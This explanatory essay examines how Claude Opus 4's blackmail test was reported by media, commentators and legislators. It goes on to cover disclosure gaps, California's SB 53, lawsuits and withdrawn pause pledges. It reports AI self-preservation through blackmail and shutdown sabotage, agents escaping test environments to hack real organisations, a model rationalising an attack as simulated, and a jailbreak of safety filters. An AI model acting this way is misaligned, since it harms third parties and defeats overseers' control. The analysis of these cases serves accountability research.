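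PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure in its headline without describing the scenario. The headline also applied Apollo's finding about deception to "Claude AI", although Apollo had tested only the early snapshot. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* identified the target as the model's creators, although it was a fictional engineer. Nolan's (2025) *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* said at the top of the article that the test was fictional, but anyone who saw only the headline could think the engineer was real.

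The omissions in Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) are harder to notice. The article mentions the fictional emails but not how often the model resorted to blackmail or that the test left it only two options, and adds that the model "did start with less drastic efforts". Anthropic had reported that the model preferred to plead when it could, and had removed that option to produce the blackmail. Axios also quoted Apollo's list of alarming actions, including attempts to write self-spreading computer worms, but ended the quotation just before Apollo's remark that these attempts would probably have failed. The article did make clear that Apollo's advice concerned an early version of the model.

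### Safety researchers and commentators

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Anthropic's whole account of the test, including every condition, in *Claude 4 You*. He considered the result a warning about future models but "essentially impossible to trigger unless you're actively trying to". He then concluded that Opus 4 and similar models have a general drive to preserve themselves, which is a stronger claim than the card supports. Anthropic had prompted the model to think about its goals, and found that its misbehaviour did not generally suggest any specific goal consistent across situations.

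Mowshowitz also collected other people's reactions. Drake Thomas pointed out that earlier models also resorted to blackmail, but nobody had looked for it before. Since the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not seem to blackmail anyone in practice, he thought the scenario must be some distance from normal use. Cate Hall was disturbed that so many people now treated blackmail by an AI as obvious, when sceptics had until recently disputed that it would happen. She worried that people would decide it was unimportant because it had not happened to them.

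Aengus Lynch, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that blackmail occurred "across all frontier models", though early headlines had made it look like a defect of Claude. A month later the company published a follow-up covering 16 models, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the company emphasized that the problem was not unique to its own models.

### Sceptics

Some sceptics rightly called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic had itself described how it was contrived. Fortune (2025) also called the experiment "highly engineered" in its June coverage of the follow-up. The artificial setup is a good reason not to treat 84% as an everyday rate, but it can still provide evidence about what the model would do under extreme pressure, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

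A more serious objection is that the Opus 4 result lacks proper baselines and controls. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, which had the same weakness and relied on anecdotes. That field collapsed after one of its researchers, Herb Terrace, recorded every exchange between a chimp called Nim and his trainers and analysed the signs statistically. The Opus 4 result is better than an anecdote because it comes with a rate, and the follow-up at least allowed comparisons between models.

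Others saw the disclosure as marketing. Bæk (2025), writing on a software company's blog, argued that Anthropic was using transparency and safety rhetoric to strengthen its position. There is some evidence for this. Before the launch, Anthropic product lead Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that sharing the company's safety standards put pressure on other companies to improve (*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, 2025). KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, later reported that chief executive Dario Amodei mentioned Claude 4's worrying test results while backing SB 53, which also requires competitors to publish safety information.

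Disclosure was therefore useful to Anthropic, but this does not make the result false or unimportant. Goldman reported that the disclosure also drew a backlash on social media, where some people said the findings made users distrust both the model and the company.

The blog Strange Loop Canon mistakenly combined two findings, saying that the model, when provoked, could blackmail a user and also report that person to the authorities. The blackmail victim was a fictional engineer. The reports to authorities came from different tests, in which users were doing something seriously wrong and the model had access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative". The post also includes the claim that Anthropic's safety training had turned Claude into a "hall-monitor". That was premature as an explanation of the blackmail, because Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it did not initially know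 what was causing such failures.

### Legislators

Representative Neal Dunn raised the test at a hearing on 25 June 2025. He stressed that it was an experiment but left out the rate and the forced choice (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025, transcript). He also said the model tried to avoid being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary". The part about instructions was wrong and fits a different test, in which the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 model to allow a shutdown and o3 sabotaged it. Dunn's fear that his computer might use his banking data against him went well beyond the evidence about normal use.

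Anthropic's account to Congress was also incomplete. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark, the company's head of policy, called the test an "extreme experimental situation" and acknowledged that the company had not seen the behaviour in the real world. But he wrote that the model had attempted blackmail "in some scenarios", omitting the 84% rate and the two options, and described the victim as an executive. He used the example to argue for federal testing of AI models. He also claimed that America could manage such risks at home but not in China, a comparison for which the blackmail test provides no evidence.

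In Britain, the Bishop of Hereford used the blackmail finding to support an international moratorium. According to lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, he told the House of Lords that "early experimental examples of super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers. He kept the word "experimental", but Opus 4 was not superintelligent and the victim was not one of its programmers.

In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, recorded as *Superintelligent AI*, one peer thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. The peer then cited another Anthropic model, which had carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks in a cyberattack that the peer attributed to Chinese state-sponsored hackers.

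### Stuart Russell in Geneva

At a UN conference on AI in Geneva in July 2026, Stuart Russell reduced the finding to one word, "blackmailing": "These systems are blackmailing, deceiving, launching nuclear weapons in tests." Axios took the quotation from a social media post by Maxime Fournes of the campaign group PauseAI, so Russell may have given more context in the speech.

The sentence is incomplete but not wrong, if "in tests" applies to all three verbs. A reader who missed those two words would think AI systems were already blackmailing people. The plural "these systems" is fair for the blackmail claim, given the follow-up on 16 models, but the nuclear launches must come from other research.

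Russell called such results "fire alarms". He was warning about what more capable systems might do, so his point doesn't depend on how often Opus 4 met the scenario in practice. But the results were already more than a year old, and his sentence doesn't account for companies' attempts to fix the problem. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that one kind of training had cut misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero in experiments on older Claude models.

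The table shows which of the main facts each account included.

| Account | It was a test | Instruction about goals | Only two options | 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BBC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goldman | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shibu | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Axios, May 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clark, written testimony | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dunn | Yes | No | No | No |
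| Bishop of Hereford | Yes | No | No | No |
| Russell, as quoted | Yes | No | No | No |

Clark and Axios could have mentioned the forced choice, even though spoken remarks are short and have to leave some things out. It takes only a few words to explain and changes the meaning more than any other detail.

### A long card as proof of safety

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and treat a detailed card as evidence that the model is safe. Willison noted that the Opus 4 card was nearly three times as long as its predecessor, and Mowshowitz compared it favourably with the "slim" reports of other companies. A card's length is reasonable evidence of the company's effort, but it doesn't show what the company found.

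Clark came close to this mistake at the hearing. When Dunn asked whether he should be worried, Clark said no, because AI companies do this safety research and "publish it openly". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz agreed there was no need to worry yet, but objected that Clark hadn't explained why. A company can openly publish evidence that its model is dangerous. After a further exchange about models with hidden behaviour, Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

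Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, set up AISafetyClaims.org to examine whether companies' test results support their conclusions about safety. In a June 2025 post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported that their models did well on tests of dangerous capabilities, particularly in biology and hacking, without explaining why these results indicated safety. He also argued that the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities and published too little for outsiders to judge how much they had missed.

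OpenAI's biology tests for o3 are a good example:

1. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so had not yet crossed its High threshold.
2. It supported this with four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that it was becoming too easy to measure further progress. On the others, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts.
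3. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold instead of above it, or what results would have changed its mind.

OpenAI's conclusion could still be right, since answering biology questions is different from guiding a novice through laboratory work. But readers cannot infer that conclusion from the published scores.

For Opus 4, Anthropic instead argued that it could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons, so it applied them as a precaution. It based this choice on tests of dangerous capabilities, not on the blackmail findings. Goldman's summary, that the model launched with stricter protocols "as a result of its tests", could easily lead readers to think the blackmail prompted them.

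Anthropic's approach avoids the gap in OpenAI's argument but makes safety depend on how well the safeguards work. When the company repeated its biology-related prompts with the new safeguards on, they blocked every harmful response. But those prompts were plain requests that made no attempt to evade the filters. The research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards for six hours and found a simple trick that got past the filter on users' messages. Adam Gleave, whose account Mowshowitz quotes, said the filter on the model's answers also posed little difficulty. Anthropic's result was accurate, but readers would have been wrong to take it as proof that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

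A detailed card can also contain errors. In September 2025 Anthropic corrected its figures for a test of how its coding tool handled impossible tasks, according to the changelog in the revised *System Card* (2025). It had published the right figures a month earlier, in a supplement for its next model.

### Who reads model documentation

Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who criticised Stanford's index, thinks system cards are mainly for specialists. Goldman quoted him describing the people who need this information as "people like me", who track AI to prevent unintended harm and are "a minority in the world". If he is right, most people will learn about a card only through someone else's summary.

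Researchers have studied model documentation more than how people read it. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, Stanford's benchmarking project. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no support. The sample did not include the leading developers' long system cards, so the percentages may not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI.

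*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) covers larger developers, checking three model reports from spring 2025 against criteria for describing chemical and biological tests. It says that publishing results can increase public trust and let outsiders examine the methods. But people may trust a report that specialists have found inadequate.

Neither study measures what readers understand. The reactions to the Opus 4 card don't measure it either, because they come from people who chose to write or speak about it. No survey appears to cover the much larger group who saw only a headline.

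### Whether candour is punished

David Manheim, another commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, compared Anthropic to the only car company to publish how many people its cars killed or injured. Such a company would look "monstrously unsafe", but would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number. By this argument, the headlines encourage companies to report less.

The first part is well supported. Anthropic drew the headlines for behaviour that was common across the industry, and users soon got OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 mini to alert the authorities in similar scenarios. Graders can also direct criticism at companies that disclose problems, as when the Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for a testing delay that the company had itself disclosed.

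There is much less evidence that backlash leads companies to disclose less. Goldman feared that it would, and pointed to models that OpenAI and Google had released without a system card or with a late one. But those models came out in March and April 2025, before the Opus 4 card, so the backlash to that card cannot have caused the omissions or delays.

Staying silent about a problem doesn't reliably protect a company either. Days after OpenAI launched a website to show how it tests its models, Palisade reported that o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. If outsiders are likely to find a problem, a company may prefer to report it first and explain the conditions in which it occurred.

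Anthropic kept publishing about the blackmail behavior after the headlines. It released the 16-model follow-up within about a month, and in 2026 it described how it had tried to fix the problem. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave it the highest grade for information sharing that July. This doesn't prove that its later cards were equally candid, which could only be shown by comparing what each card covers. Anthropic has more to gain from openness than most companies because safety is central to its reputation, so its rivals may have reacted differently.

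### Reports of real break-ins in 2026

Anthropic made a more serious disclosure on 30 July 2026. Three of its models had reached the internet from a test environment run by an outside evaluator, Irregular, and hacked the systems of three real organisations, whereas the blackmail test had no real victims. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. CFO Dive reported that it began the review in response to a similar disclosure from OpenAI.

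Lawmakers then used Anthropic's information against it. US Representative Casar's office published a letter calling for hearings and a full investigation into the company's culpability. Anthropic replied and, at the end of August, published a report on improving its alignment and security work.

The follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, sent around September, called what the reply described "troubling on its own terms". The lawmakers saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, because the earliest had gone undetected for about three months and the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They also quoted Anthropic's finding that its Mythos 5 model had recognised that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The lawmakers read the reply much more closely than most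 readers had read the Opus 4 card. They kept the details that made the model's behaviour easier to understand, and criticised the company for a specific monitoring failure.

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September, the computer scientist said that AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. He did not name a company or model in that passage, so listeners could not tell which incident he meant or whether it had begun in a test.

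The July disclosures are some evidence that fear of bad publicity does not stop companies from disclosing problems. But the hacked organisations might have discovered the intrusions themselves, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made concealment riskier. The blackmail result is a better test of whether companies will disclose problems voluntarily, because Anthropic could probably have kept it secret.

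## Missing safety reports and the complaints they led to

Unlike Anthropic, which was criticized for what it disclosed about Claude Opus 4, other developers have been criticized for disclosing too little. Google and xAI each released a leading model in 2025 without a safety report, and critics could only accuse them of breaking voluntary promises. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, California's SB 53 was in force, so the Midas Project could accuse the company of breaking the law.

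### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. In July 2023 it had promised the White House a report on every significant new model it released to the public, including the safety tests it had run. At the AI Seoul Summit it had also promised to be open about how it assessed risks and whether outsiders took part in those assessments.

Reporters and policy researchers soon noticed that the model card was missing. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But within a week it had opened the model to all users of its free Gemini app, and in early April it began charging developers for a preview version. Its promise to the White House covered public releases, with no exception for experimental ones.

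Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Critics objected that it left out the results of tests under Google's own safety framework, which covers the most severe risks. Google published fuller results later.

At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which outsiders had tested each model. Google told Time that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

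The dispute was hard to settle because neither pledge set a deadline for publishing a report. Google could argue that a late report still kept its promise, while the parliamentarians could reply that people had used the model for three weeks without the information the report was meant to give them. Neither pledge named anyone to decide between these readings, and Google faced no penalty.

### xAI's Grok 4

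xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card. Its draft framework, published that February, had promised to share test results.

Some of the first critics worked for competitors. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI objected publicly within about a week. They had an interest in making xAI look bad, but anyone could check that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders could not tell what the tests had covered or how the model had done.

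xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, along with a revised framework. The criticism may have hastened the card, but the company may also have planned to publish both documents together. The new framework was weaker in places, as SaferAI's researchers found.

xAI's unreleased safety tests were still hurting its reputation when California passed SB 53 that September. The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* cites xAI as the example of a company recently criticized for not releasing them.

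### What SB 53 changed for outsiders

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four kinds of violation:

- failing to publish a required document, or to send it to the state;
- making a false or misleading statement that the act forbids, for example about compliance with the framework;
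- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with the company's own framework.

Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The California Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but cannot sue for fines, although The Decoder named it as the enforcer. The act does not let private parties sue over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review.

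An outside group that finds a gap between a company's framework and its conduct can therefore allege a violation, but it cannot force the Attorney General to investigate. It also will not see some of the most useful evidence. According to the California Legislature's official digest of the bill, the act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, along with employees' reports and companies' assessments of the risks of using their own models internally.

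Legislators had weakened the bill before it became law. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed assessments of internal use from the documents companies must publish, and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

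Even so, the act would have given critics of Google and xAI a much stronger case. A developer must now publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, so a report three or six weeks late could be a violation in itself. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which Google's first card left out. Google might still argue that an experimental release is not deployment, because the act exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but that would be difficult to argue about a model that anyone could use in a free app.

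### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a system card on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had provided far less material than Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day with a 212-page card. The complaint that followed was about missing safeguards rather than a missing report.

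OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company's new model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, Goldman (2026) described the cybersecurity risks as unprecedented. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

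Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, set out the two sides:

1. OpenAI said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card.
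2. OpenAI said its tests and the judgement of its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But it also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.
3. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not rule out the ability in the new one. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

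Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so it had an interest in seeing the law enforced.

The Midas Project's strongest argument is about timing. A company that explains what its framework means in the same document that announces a release can choose the reading that permits the release. The argument about benchmarks is weaker, because a model can be the best available at long tasks and still fall short of the level at which OpenAI thinks extra safeguards are necessary. OpenAI had no definitive measure of that level, so neither outsiders nor the company could show whether the model had crossed it.

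The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI from a claim that it misled the public about its compliance. But the act lists failure to follow a framework as a separate violation, and the penalty section has no similar exemption for it. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's admission that the wording was ambiguous could help either side.

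Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law asks companies only to follow their own plans and be honest about them. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced a decision on the complaint since.

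### Enforcement up to December 2026

California appears to have announced no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 by early December 2026. It sued OpenAI that November, but mainly under older laws.

The case began in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. This may be because legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

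The act did not cover several other incidents either. In one of them, in May, agents that Reuters linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, also pointed out that SB 53 doesn't require companies to hire outside auditors. An earlier bill by the same senator would have, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

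OpenAI had opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In August, however, it said the act should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack that month and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. His office was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with California law, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

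Bonta sued in mid-November. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that these laws let a court order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. A million-dollar fine would also matter little to a company of OpenAI's size.

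Some of the allegations still resemble violations of SB 53. In the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and of failing to follow its own internal policies. These policies may differ from its published framework, but Bonta treats the company's safety assurances as something it can be held to.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure no grader could have found in public documents. OpenAI's response to a subpoena still gave the state less than it wanted. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's description of that response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A court has yet to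 test these allegations.

### Whether fines encourage vague promises

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. The ambiguous wording of OpenAI's framework gave the company a defence against the Midas Project's complaint. It would have had little defence if the framework had stated plainly that every model at the "High" level for cybersecurity needed the extra safeguards.

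But OpenAI wrote that wording in April 2025, months before SB 53 passed, so it can't have been a response to the new fines. The weaker wording that SaferAI found at xAI and Google DeepMind also predates the act. xAI published its revision in August 2025, before legislators passed the final bill, and Google DeepMind published its revision that September, about a week before Newsom signed the act. Google DeepMind might have anticipated the law, but both companies could also have had other reasons for the change.

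Later revisions of companies' safety frameworks don't show a general move towards vagueness. Of the top four companies in the AI Safety Index, only Google DeepMind got a lower grade for its framework in July 2026 than in December 2025, although the grades don't depend only on wording.

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its precise definition of large-scale harm uses the same figures as the law, so those figures don't show that Anthropic volunteered a stricter promise. A company with two documents could also keep its legal duties modest in one while making more ambitious voluntary promises in the other. Outsiders would then need to know which document a promise was in before they could call a breach unlawful.

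The act discourages vagueness in two ways. A company must publish a justification for any material change to its framework, which would have made the 2025 revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind harder to leave unexplained. It can also be fined for failing to publish a compliant framework, so the Attorney General could argue that a framework was too vague to address the subjects the law lists.

It is unsettled how far that argument would go. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. If the state accepts general statements, companies that make specific promises will take on more legal risk than competitors that don't.

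### The November suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, a few days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued under the unfair competition law, which, unlike SB 53, private groups can use. They generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practices they object to, which could be a difficult first step.

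Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two are letting AI systems improve themselves and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control.

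The nonprofits rely heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said. The opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes these statements:

| Company | Statement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25% |
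| Anthropic | Its amended share-offering document warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" |
| Google | A Google DeepMind paper described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged concerns about cybersecurity, biological risks and keeping control of superintelligence |

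The complaint's opening also cites press reports of hacking by AI agents, but it doesn't mention a grade from the AI Safety Index or any other scheme. Bot Mutiny's account of the case doesn't mention one either. The omission is notable because the nonprofits make nearly the same claim as the Future of Life Institute's panel, which had concluded only four months earlier that none of the leading companies had an explicit strategy for controlling future AI.

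The companies' own words are probably more useful in court than the grades. A defendant can dismiss a low grade as the opinion of a panel with strong views about AI, but it cannot easily dismiss its own chief executive's statements that way. But Altman's statement is more than ten years old, and Musk's dates from 2014. The statements show that the speakers thought AI could be extremely dangerous, but they don't show that any particular model is unsafe or that developing it is illegal.

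The case could also make executives and company lawyers more cautious about discussing risk. Anthropic warned about insurance in a document meant to tell investors what could go wrong, and the nonprofits quoted the warning within days. If such warnings regularly become evidence against the companies that make them, companies may write shorter and less specific ones, as they might when writing a framework to avoid fines.

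Bot Mutiny also cites a CBS News report on a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

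## The withdrawn pause pledges and whether grades change conduct

A law like California's can punish a company for breaking its safety framework, but the company can still rewrite the framework. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pause pledge. Such a pledge commits a company to stop developing or deploying a model that reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. That July the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first of nine companies but asked it to restore the pledge. No company appears to have restored a pause pledge by early December. These pledges are a hard test of whether grades change conduct, because pausing would hurt a company far more than publishing a document would.

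### What Anthropic promised

In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It also explained what it would do if a model needed stronger protections than the company had ready:

1. It would look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network.
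2. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.
3. It would "pause training" of any equally capable model until the stronger security was in place.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the total risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

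According to GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version, in October 2024. The pledge was therefore already conditional when Anthropic dropped it, although many people had thought it was binding and, in GovAI's view, Anthropic failed to correct them.

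### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in some situations, depending on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in building a "highly capable" model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
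| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic does not list the situation in the last row, but it follows from the other rows. The company writes that this situation, a careful developer pausing while others move ahead, has not happened yet but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". The commitments to delay also apply only to models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

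Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with biological weapons. GovAI points out that the change affects stronger measures for future models. For example, security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports its progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it decided to continue. These reports cover some models that only its staff can use. A report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it.

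Anthropic's new policy still commits it to maintaining its current protections and publishing Risk Reports, so Zvi Mowshowitz goes too far when he argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the policy is a commitment. But readers can only learn from a Risk Report that a model is dangerous, whereas the old pledge was supposed to stop Anthropic from releasing it.

### Anthropic's reasons

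Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic (2026) adds that its danger thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade them.

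Anthropic also argues that a single company may be unable to meet the highest security requirements, citing a report from the research organisation RAND that calls the top level "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it says this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

According to GovAI, another problem with the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

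These are serious arguments, and the evidence on thresholds is specific enough to be convincing. The claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe is harder to assess, because no leading developer has tried one. GovAI accepts that the problem is real but points out that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to solve it. A report that calls the risk unacceptable, from a company that releases the model anyway, would attract less attention than a pause. GovAI also argues that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

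### Similar changes at other companies

The Future of Life Institute counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that weakened or dropped pause pledges. Its key findings treat the four companies together, but their policies differ:

- **OpenAI:** In April 2025 it gave itself the option of adjusting its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It kept its promise to halt development at its most dangerous capability level.
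- **Google DeepMind:** In September 2025 it added a provision that lets it justify a release by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found nothing similar in the previous version.
- **Meta:** The "uniquely enable" test in its 2025 framework already made its danger threshold depend on competitors' models.

Anthropic was therefore not the first company to make its safeguards depend on competitors. It went further than OpenAI by removing the pledge itself, but it was more open about the change.

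GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Google DeepMind and Meta published new frameworks in April 2026, two months after that decision. But both had already tied their safeguards to competitors' behaviour, so the timing is weak evidence that they were following Anthropic.

### How graders responded

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute asked Anthropic to reverse its decision and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". Its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta don't mention pause pledges, although it had accused all four companies of retreating.

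Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, went further in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the results. He said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's new policy does allow it to release a model while acknowledging a significant risk, but it must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. This shows that the company is willing to release models in some dangerous situations, not that it plans to.

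The grades were much milder than the comments. Anthropic stayed in first place, and its grade for safety frameworks rose. The reviewers may have credited the Risk Reports and what the institute calls a "comparatively detailed safety framework with commitments for third-party audits". A reader who compared only the two grades would conclude that Anthropic's promises had improved.

SaferAI's published score of 34% is for Anthropic's earlier policy, so anyone who cites it for the current one gives Anthropic credit for a pledge it has withdrawn. Although Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's explanation with the unexplained changes at other companies, Anthropic still withdrew the pledge.

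### How an average hides a lost promise

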